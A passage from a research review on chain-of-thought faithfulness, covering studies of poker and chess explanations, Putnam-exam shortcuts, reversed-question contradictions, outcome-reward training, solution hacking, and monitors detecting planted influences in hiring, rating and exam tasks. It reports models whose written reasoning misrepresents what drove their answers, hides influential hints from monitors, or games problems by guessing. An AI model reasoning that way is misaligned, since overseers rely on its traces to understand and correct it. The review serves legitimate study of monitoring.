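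Even a stated equity of 0.42 may not be the estimate the model used. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what three open models stated about hidden facts in games with what a probe, a simple statistical model trained for this purpose, could read from their internal activity. In four of five tests, including one on an opponent's hidden poker card, the probe was more accurate than the model's statement. Some of Wang's "wrong estimates" could therefore be reporting errors. But the models also didn't make good use of the more accurate information, since acting optimally on the probe's readings would have improved their results in about 95% of games.

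### From poker to negotiations

Wang presents poker as a calibration step towards evaluating social simulations, in which language models act as traders, negotiators or members of a community. Wang claims the method can transfer to any simulation with an approximate reference for good behaviour.

Checking whether an action matches a stated decision should carry over easily, since it needs only a tag and a log. To check the reasoning, researchers would also need the agent to state the values behind its decision. A negotiating agent could write down the lowest price it would accept, the current offer and its decision, and a program could compare them. Researchers could require an essay grader to give marks for argument and style, and a rule for combining them. If the grader gives 4 for argument and 8 for style, with equal weights, its score should be 6. A program would flag a score of 5 without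 any answer key.

However, the program couldn't check whether the score of 4 for argument was right. In poker, bad estimates were the largest group of categorized errors for both models, and Wang found them only by comparing each estimate with a simulation. In essay grading, errors of that kind would go unnoticed. The model might also write down a required formula without using it, as with the poker rule.

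Wang acknowledges that poker involves no persuasion, conversation or formation of social norms. Wang also notes that the labelled lines may themselves change how a model behaves, and that the study used them with only two models. Wang predicts that agents in social simulations will drift from their assigned personalities towards a generic caution, but calls this an untested hypothesis.

The only hint in its favour is that Haiku matched the reference about as often when told to play a tight, aggressive style (55.5%) as with a minimal prompt (53.1%). This is very weak evidence, because a player could fold and raise quite different hands under the two prompts and still match the reference equally often.

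### Recovering a chess move from its explanation

Another way to study an explanation is to mask the answer and see whether a reader can still work it out. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, did this with 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose a move for each puzzle and explained it in one of three styles: briefly, as a calculation, or as a lesson. Parfenova masked the moves and gave the board and the masked explanation to a second model, the decoder, which had to name the move.

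When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the chosen move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style, but the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 7% to 10% of the puzzles, and a good explanation of a wrong move should lead the decoder to that move, so the gap isn't a fault in the explanations.

The choice of decoder mattered far more than the style. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move 7% to 8% of the time, and Qwen3-32B 6% to 10%. GPT-4.1-mini may be better at decoding its own explanations, or it may choose the same move again from the board. A test with the board alone would help separate these possibilities, but Parfenova ran that control only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles.

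| What the decoder received | Chosen move recovered, Llama-3.3-70B | Chosen move recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Explanation without the board | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanation added 2.7 percentage points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, and neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the success with unmasked text came from reading the move directly in the explanation. In an audit of 60 masked explanations, 57% still contained words about promoting a pawn, which can give away the move.

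Parsing affected these results too. Llama returned a usable move in only about half of the board-only cases and 44% of those with a masked explanation, and Parfenova counted the rest as failures. Among usable replies, Llama recovered 7 of 76 moves from the board alone and 11 of 65 with the masked explanation. Excluding the unusable replies therefore raises the apparent gain from 2.7 percentage points to 7.7, though this is based on very few cases. The same decoder returned a usable move almost every time in the 200-puzzle test, so the unusable replies here probably reflect a formatting problem.

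Fluent chess talk can mislead a model even when it has nothing to do with the position. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank every legal move in 50 puzzles. It put the correct move in its top three 42% of the time with the board alone, and 26% of the time after reading a brief explanation of a different puzzle. When the masked explanation was for the right puzzle, the move it explained rose only modestly in the ranking.

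Explanations that mentioned familiar chess ideas were easier to decode, but the moves they accompanied were not much better. In pawn endings, recovery was 55% when the explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings, such as promotion, and 26% when it did not. The moves were correct 14% and 11% of the time, respectively.

### Why recovery does not establish a cause

Suppose a model has memorised a puzzle and plays the king forward at once, then writes that the king must lead the pawn up the board. A decoder could recover the move perfectly from that sentence, but deleting the sentence would not change the move, because the model had already made it. Conversely, a note such as "same idea as last time" might determine a model's next move but be useless to a decoder that had not seen the previous game.

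Parfenova accepts this and treats recovery as a test of whether an explanation contains information about the decision. The ranking experiment does show that text has a causal effect, but the effect is on Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in choosing the original moves.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran the missing kind of experiment on a different chess model, which reasons in unwritten "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself in place of words. After reinforcement learning, 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing its thoughts with random noise, or with one fixed list that contained nothing about the board, left its play unchanged. Replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 9%. If Kshirsagar had tried only the zeros, the thoughts would have looked essential. The result resembles that of the ORION experiment with scrambled words. It doesn't show whether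 written chess explanations matter, but the same replacements could be tried on them.

A reader can correctly predict a model's output for the wrong reasons. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identified two of them: the reader may guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may simply restate the output. The paper therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation, and records whether the explanation alone gives away, or "leaks", the answer. Leaking is not necessarily a defect, since by the paper's estimate human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

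Both problems persist when modern language models are the readers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of those outputs were errors by design, so a reader that always gave the right answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, readers with no explanation or examples matched it more than 70% of the time, and explanations usually added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which category each label stood for.

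The corresponding controls are easy to run for an essay grader. A second model could try to predict the score from the essay alone, with a masked explanation, and with an explanation written for another essay. None of these comparisons requires a correct grade. They would measure how much the explanation reveals about the score, but testing whether the explanation affected the score would still require an editing experiment.

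### A chess model that plays and explains

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen at Princeton introduced QUEEN, a four-billion-parameter model that plays chess at about grandmaster level and explains its moves. They estimated its Lichess rating at 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster there and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. QUEEN joins a language model to Leela, a chess network that plays strongly but produces no text. It writes an analysis, then its best move and the line of play it predicts will follow.

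To produce training data, QUEEN examines the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model merges those analyses into one explanation of the original position. The team filters the results with a chess engine, trains QUEEN on what remains and repeats the process. During this search, the analysis of later positions helps to select the move. Once trained, QUEEN produces similar text without searching, so it may describe a comparison that it no longer makes.

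On ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, and its whole predicted line did so 66.6% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the prose for its use of chess concepts, giving QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. These checks of the explanations measure whether the chess is sound and well described, but a model can give a sound line of play for a move it chose for some other reason.

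Bhaskar and colleagues considered whether QUEEN copies Leela's choice and adds an explanation afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN's choice differed from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move from Leela's internal representation of the board and then rationalise it. The language model can use that representation at every word, including the words that name the move, just as a driving model can plan from its cameras. In the paper's abridged example, the prose names the best move before most of the analysis. The researchers could test whether the analysis affects the final choice by rewriting it and letting QUEEN continue from there.

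Chess engines can also supply training data and rewards. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) used them for both and found that the choice of training data affected whether a model's reasoning agreed with its move.

### Judges that nobody can check against a board

Chess claims have definite answers, so researchers can use them to test AI judges. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into small claims and had a judge model verify them with chess software. For example, the software can list every square that a queen on e4 attacks, which settles whether it attacks the bishop on b4. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable claims wrong when it wrote without such tools and 9.2% wrong when it wrote with them.

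An earlier method has a judge model rate the commentary as a whole. The judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent passage in which two of the three main claims were false. A judge of essay-grading traces could be just as wrong about whether an argument is thin, and there would be no reference like a list of attacked squares to reveal the mistake.

Without such a reference, researchers can still compare their measurement methods with one another. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three automatic methods to judge whether 10,276 traces acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the model's answer. Matching set phrases gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the unmatched cases raised it to 82.6%, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. Model rankings also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve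 by the panel method and seventh by Claude's verdicts.

The two methods disagreed most on hints in which someone expressed an opinion about the answer. The panel method counted 97.3% of those traces as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 53.9%. They differed mainly because a trace can mention an opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer, and Claude's instructions required it to be presented as a reason. In poker, a tag could settle what a player had decided, because "call" and "raise" are different words in a log. Asking a model to tag whether a hint influenced it, however, would draw its attention to the hint and add another statement that might be false.

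## Mathematics, where steps and proofs can be checked

The first problem of the 2024 Putnam exam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The only such n is 1. A student could reach this answer by proving it, by trying a few values and guessing, or by remembering it, and a marker who saw only "n = 1" could not tell which.

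### A correct answer, a valid derivation and a faithful record

A valid derivation has to show that n = 1 works and that no other value of n does. For n = 1, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2 give 2 + 6 = 8. For n = 2, remainders after division by 3 show that a, b and c must all be multiples of 3. For any larger n, all three must be even. In either case, dividing them by the common factor gives a smaller solution, and positive integers can't keep shrinking forever. This argument meets the grading standard in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), which requires that all key steps are present, every step is correct, and the final answer is right.

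That standard doesn't cover how the author found the argument. A model might recognise the problem from its training data, recall that the answer is 1, and then write out the proof above. The proof would be valid but a false account of how the model reached its answer.

A proof checker applies the standard mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true given the axioms. An AI system could try ten thousand proofs almost at random and keep the one that passed, and the kernel would accept it just as it would accept a proof the system had planned from the start. The kernel checks only the formal text, not the search that produced it or any reasoning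 trace the model wrote along the way.

Checking a proof also doesn't establish whether the formal theorem matches the original question. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), models translated English logic problems into formal statements and tried to prove them. For 3% to 5% of the problems in one collection, the checker accepted both a proof that the conclusion was true and a proof that it was false. An AI judge traced seven of these cases to contradictory premises, from which any conclusion can be proved.

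A correct answer is even weaker evidence that the steps behind it are sound. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unsupported by the text still reached the correct answer.

### Illogical shortcuts on the Putnam exam

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting an influence or editing a reasoning trace. One of its studies used 215 Putnam problems with hard-to-guess answers to search for illogical shortcuts, in which a model simplifies a problem through clearly illogical reasoning without acknowledging it.

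In its solution to the 2024 problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works. For n = 2, it tried only a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fails. It then said that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The trace contains no such examination, and one failed example can't rule out infinitely many others.

The team looked for such steps only in solutions with correct answers, because an illogical step before a wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, including whether the final answer depended on the step, whether the deduction was obviously invalid, and whether the model that wrote the solution later corrected or acknowledged it. One researcher reviewed every solution that Claude flagged. In a revised version of the paper, the team repeated the automatic part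 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Correct solutions | Confirmed shortcuts | Flagged by newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (19%) | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 114 | 5 (4%) | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 | 3 (4%) | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 (1%) | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 (24%) | 43% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 115 | 1 (1%) | 17% |

(The percentages for confirmed shortcuts in the two Qwen models come from the paper's own counts. Its table of rates gives 8.7% and 2.4%, apparently because it swaps the two totals.)

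Under both judges, reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary models from the same developer. The shortcut rates are much less certain than this ranking. The newer judge flagged far more solutions, partly because nobody seems to have reviewed its verdicts by hand. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than the team suggests, because nearly all steps contain no shortcut. In the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without extended thinking, the researchers confirmed shortcuts in 21 of 1,261 steps, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 98% of the time.

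A shortcut makes the derivation invalid, but it is weaker evidence that the trace is unfaithful, since a model may accurately record bad reasoning. The team therefore asked each model to judge its own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its flawed solutions, which suggests that it could have recognized the errors. But it also flagged an illogical step in 40 of its other 56 solutions, so flagging all 13 is weaker evidence of that ability than it first appears.

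When Claude attempted the same 13 problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut, which indicates that the shortcuts were not random slips. Five of those 17 solutions reached the right answer, so counting shortcuts only in correct solutions probably misses most of them.

### Asking the same question in reverse

The same paper tests for after-the-fact justification, in which a model chooses an answer for an unstated reason and then writes an argument for it. The test uses factual comparisons instead of mathematics and relies on asking each question in both directions.

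For example, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. The model put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages and, in seven of ten responses, put *The Great Hunt* at over 800, which supports answering yes. When they asked instead whether *House of Leaves* is longer, the model put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten responses, which also supports answering yes. Each trace looks sound on its own, so finding the inconsistency requires comparing responses to both questions.

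The team collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions. The model had to lean towards either yes or no across all questions of that type, such as those about which book is longer. And this lean had to favor the wrong answer on the less accurate question.

The first version of the paper used 7,400 pairs comparing neighbouring items in sorted lists, so the two values were often close. For the revised version, the team built a new set of 4,834 pairs with a minimum gap between the two values and used a model to filter out ambiguous questions.

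| Model | Unfaithful pairs, first version | Unfaithful pairs, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 0.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell ninefold when the questions were revised, though the criteria stayed the same. Unclear questions and near ties probably caused much of the original rate. One annotator still judged 2.0% of a sample of the revised pairs ambiguous, which is higher than the measured rate for nine of the 16 models and settings in the revised version. The evidence of a real effect is therefore good for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but weak for the stronger models.

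Even a real contradiction doesn't establish that the model chose its answer first. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then produce the answer. But they also found that a probe of Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity before it began to reason could predict how often it would say yes to a given type of question. The best probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between types. This is evidence that the model leaned toward an answer early, but not that this leaning produced any particular page count. The answer may also have depended on an invented page count once the model had written it down. Changing "800" to "600" in the trace would test this, but they did not edit any traces.

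The two models' unfaithful pairs also differ in type. According to an automatic classifier, all of DeepSeek-R1's involved changed facts, while in 94% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the model reasoned the same way in both directions but failed to reverse its final yes or no. Human labels for a sample from the first version put the Claude figure at 84%. This mismatch between trace and answer is closer to DeepThinkVLA's gripper closing after a plan to open it than to an invented justification.

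### Shortcuts in newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and no one seems to have directly replicated the paired-question test on the models of 2026. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives further examples of unfaithful reasoning without planted influences in a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, but reports no rates.

The closest later test of shortcuts is by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or working backwards instead of using the skill the problem is meant to test. In mathematics, a panel of AI judges flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of those to competition problems and 41.3% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, the flagged share of correct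 answers to competition problems and the hardest problems ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. It was about 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures are rough. Judged against the labels of experts with PhDs, the panel missed 39% of hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. With those error rates, the panel would overcount hacked solutions whenever the true rate was below about 30%, although Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds.

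Solution hacking also differs from unfaithfulness, because a model may openly describe its shortcut. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It wrote that the primes must be near the number's sixth root, about 200,162, then tested nearby odd numbers until a sequence matched. Its written reasoning may well be a faithful record of how it found the answer. It is also a valid proof, since a number has only one set of prime factors, though it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test.

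### Training that rewards only the answer

When answers can be checked, a program can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning by marking only the answer, not the reasoning trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (April 2026) measured how this training affects two properties of traces.

Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token (a word or part of a word) and forced an answer. They then compared p_k, the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, with p_T, its probability after the full trace of T tokens:

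Causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 0 means cutting the trace never changed the probability, so the model's answer was already fixed before it began to write. This test is a finer version of the truncation test by Lanham and colleagues.

Sufficiency measures whether the trace alone points to an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers use this score to test whether someone else could check the reasoning. They call the test permissive because a trace can pass with steps missing.

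They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can mark. The tasks include geometry, small sudokus, sorting, and rotating grids of numbers. The model trained on 20,000 examples per task. It wrote eight solutions to each example, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight.

Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In an extreme case with a different small model, the whole trace for a number puzzle became "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

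The researchers also trained copies of the model to answer immediately, without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the models that wrote traces, or slightly better, so the model had little need for a trace in many of these low-scoring tasks. On the other tasks, writing a trace raised final accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points.

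The result was different on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Neither score measures whether a trace's argument is valid, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a tilted square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model's trace described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5, so a reader following the trace would reach the right answer by a wrong argument.

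Two changes to the training raised both causal importance and sufficiency. One was to show the model worked solutions from a stronger model before training it on rewards. On eight tasks with very low scores, training on rewards alone lowered causal importance from about 0.1 to 0.05 and left sufficiency below 0.1. When the model was first shown 512 worked solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 and sufficiency at about 0.75.

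The other change, adding either score to the reward, raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. But an answer can depend on a trace that makes no sense. After training with a reward for causal importance, one trace for a puzzle about a string of ones and zeros contained a list of 39 apparently meaningless numbers and ended with 557 as the answer.

### Does checkability make reasoning more faithful?

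There is some evidence that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning traces more faithful. Yu and colleagues' training made traces on hard mathematics problems more causally important, and it depended on a program to mark the answers. Newer models also tend to take fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found that the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions, then rose to 35.2% in the next. Training on checkable problems may have contributed to these falls, though the study didn't test their cause.

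However, checkable answers are not enough to ensure faithful reasoning. Causal importance fell on nearly half of the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, all of which had checkable answers. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) used artificial arithmetic problems in which every step has a right answer. In some problems, one number made a result of 0 likely regardless of the intermediate step's result. Models skipped the intermediate step more often on those problems, much as a driving model can skip its trace when it is given the car's speed.

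A similar pattern appears in tests on everyday knowledge with known answers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), deleting the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs. But on questions about anachronisms, inserting a wrong trace changed more than half of each model's answers, a result similar to that for Alpamayo 1.5.

The task's need for written reasoning explains these results better. Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and traces scored lowest on tasks that the model could learn without them. Earlier work also found that traces improve accuracy far more in mathematics than on commonsense questions. Mathematics may therefore seem to produce faithful reasoning because many of its problems are too long to solve in one pass. If so, reasoning on a long problem with no answer key would seem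 faithful too.

But a model is also more likely to guess when a problem is too hard for it, which would explain why solution hacking rises so steeply with difficulty. A harder task could therefore make the answer depend more on the trace while making the derivation less valid.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) study dependence and correctness separately. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it, then measure how much the model also relies on the rest of the trace. If step 5 follows from steps 2 and 3 but the model's probability of writing it also depends on step 4, they count the extra dependence as unfaithful, though some of it may be harmless, such as reusing step 4's notation. Across mathematics and questions that combine several facts, this measure had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct,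 so checking answers would not reliably identify unfaithful traces.

None of these studies varied checkability while keeping the task the same. A researcher could do so by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one graded by a program and the other rated by an AI judge, and comparing their causal importance scores.

Failures are easier to see when steps can be checked, which biases comparisons between domains. Researchers could identify the Putnam shortcut because one failed example cannot prove a general claim. If an essay grader writes that "a careful reading" shows the argument to be thin, but its trace shows no sign of such a reading, a judge may well accept the claim. A study that counted such failures would probably find more in mathematics even if the essay grader's traces were no more faithful.

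The paired-question test is less affected by this problem. A grader that rates essay A above essay B in one conversation and B above A in another has contradicted itself, whichever essay is better. Arcuschin and colleagues expect such biases to be harder to detect in matters of judgement, because there may be good arguments for both answers and neither trace has to contain a false statement. A researcher could still count the contradictions, but would have no checkable fact, such as a page count, to show where the reasoning had changed.

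## Hidden influences on judgements with and without a right answer

Researchers can't tell what influenced an essay grader from the fact that it contradicts itself. In a planted-influence test, they add the influence themselves, so they know what to look for in the reasoning trace. They have run these tests on judgements with and without a right answer.

### The test, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two flights. The researcher first asks the question several times to find out which airline the model normally recommends. The researcher then asks again with a passing remark added, for example that people have criticised that airline for its labour practices. If the recommendation stays the same, the researcher sets the case aside, since nothing shows that the remark had an effect. If the model switches airlines, a second model, called the monitor, reads the trace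 and judges whether it reveals the remark's role. The detection rate is the share of switches in which the monitor judges that it does.

A model can also change its answer by chance, in which case there is no hidden influence for its trace to include. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A test with hints that did not account for chance would have counted those 16 changes as hidden influences.

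### Four tasks and seven models

Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran the test on four kinds of task with seven reasoning models. The everyday choices, such as between flights or payment services, each had two about equally attractive options, and the researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way in at least four of five baseline runs. For the ratings, models scored essays, poems, job candidates and the urgency of medical cases from 1 to 10. A detail counted only if it moved the average score by at least half a point and the shift was statistically significant. One such detail was that the grader's boss had written the essay.

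The multiple-choice questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and the planted detail was that the correct answer was always in the same position in the worked examples before each question. In the coding tasks, models wrote Python programs using any library they liked, and the user mentioned something non-technical about a library, such as its developers' poor treatment of volunteers.

The monitor, GPT-5, was told which detail to look for but not whether the answer had changed. A real supervisor would rarely have the advantage of knowing which detail to look for.

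| Task | Is there a right answer? | Influences detected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | No | 16% | 0.16 |
| Ratings | No | 57% | 0.49 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Yes | 19% | 0.18 |
| Open-ended coding | Not for the choice of library | 93% | 0.81 |

The overall score lowers the detection rate to account for false alarms. It multiplies that rate by the geometric mean of how often the monitor correctly reports no influence in two cases: when the detail was present but the answer stayed the same, and when the detail was absent. For coding, these two rates were 78% and 97%, so the score is 0.93 × √(0.78 × 0.97) = 0.81.

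Whether a task has a right answer does not explain the order of the scores. Only the exam questions had an answer key for the judgement that shifted, and they scored almost as low as the everyday choices. The ratings show a similar pattern. The monitor detected 83% of the influences on essay grades, 54% on poems, 46% on job candidates and 42% on medical urgency, although urgency comes closer to having a right answer than essay quality does.

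These four tasks can't rule out that whether an answer can be checked has some effect, because the tasks also differed in the kind of detail and in how the researchers scored them. A rating detail counted as detected if the monitor found its influence in most of the repeated runs, while the other tasks counted single answers. On the exam questions, noticing the pattern counted as revealing it, so a stricter standard would have made that score even lower.

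Chance switches could also have lowered some of the figures, but they can't explain the result for everyday choices, where models switched 31% to 53% of the time. Even if half of those switches happened by chance, the monitor would have detected at most 32% of the real influences. The 19% figure for exam questions is less secure. Models got most of these questions wrong, so their answers were probably unstable, and only 10% to 34% of answers flipped. That figure also averages two very different results, since the monitor detected the pattern's influence in 75% of flips by Grok 3 Mini and 5% of flips by the other six models.

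Some of the details planted in the everyday choices, such as hidden fees and data breaches, were relevant to the user because they are good reasons to avoid a service. A model that switched because of a breach may have given sound advice, but if its trace left out the breach, the reason would still have been hidden.

When users explicitly told models to act on the detail, the monitor detected its influence in 60% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. By contrast, ordinary instructions from developers lowered detection. Telling models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection on everyday choices from 16% to 5%, but models switched almost as often as before. In essay grading, an instruction to focus on the text lowered detection only from 83% to 69%, while detection for job candidates fell from 46% to 9%.

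### When using the detail takes several steps

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested whether a detail shows up more often when the model has to reason its way to it. They replaced the remark about an airline with scattered facts about which company owns which. A model had to follow the chain of ownership to tell which airline was linked to the wrongdoing. A similar wrongdoer appeared near the other option but had no link to it, so a model couldn't identify the linked airline just by which one was mentioned near a wrongdoer.

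The chains had six steps for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which could still follow six steps without writing anything down. On everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%. (It started at 12% instead of 16% because only some details could become chains.) Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Opus, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. On coding, detection was already high and hardly changed, from 84% to 82%.

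This is good evidence for the necessity argument, because the kind of task stayed the same and only the work needed to use the detail changed. It also shows that the argument applies to a judgement with no right answer. The monitor still missed about half of the switches, but the content of the facts may not have caused some of those, since a large block of facts about company ownership might change a recommendation just by cluttering the prompt. The researchers controlled for this on the coding tasks by comparing each chain with an equally long neutral one, but on everyday choices they compared it with a prompt that had no chain.

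For the three Claude models, the monitor had only a summary of the trace, because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide the full text. A summary could leave out the detail's role. But this can't be the main reason for the low figures, because on the exam questions the monitor also missed nearly every influence on three models whose full traces it had.

### Hints on exam questions

Most tests of reasoning models have used exam questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in such questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to the summary in *Lie to Me*, they also found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

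*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and Young also used the traces from those cases to compare ways of judging whether a model had acknowledged the hint. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relationship with model size.

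The kind of hint made a large difference even though every question had a right answer.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

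The contrast could be even greater within a single model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint about the grader in 96.4% of cases and the professor's opinion in 24.2%. The rate differed by 72 points with the same model and questions, so the existence of an answer key can't be what determines it.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differed even more between studies. It acknowledged 84.9% of Young's hints, but Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor almost never detected that the answer pattern had influenced it. Both tests used multiple-choice questions. The most likely explanation is that the model can easily repeat a sentence about a professor or a grader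 in its trace, but may never have put a pattern across several examples into words.

People who see only a model's final answer learn much less about the influence of hints than people who also see its reasoning trace. In a rough keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Hiring and loan decisions

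Researchers must think of a detail before they can plant it in a prompt. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such details for three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. One AI model read a few sample applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. Another wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite, and the model under test decided on both. An attribute counted as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in its traces in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. A mention counted as a citation even if the model dismissed the attribute.

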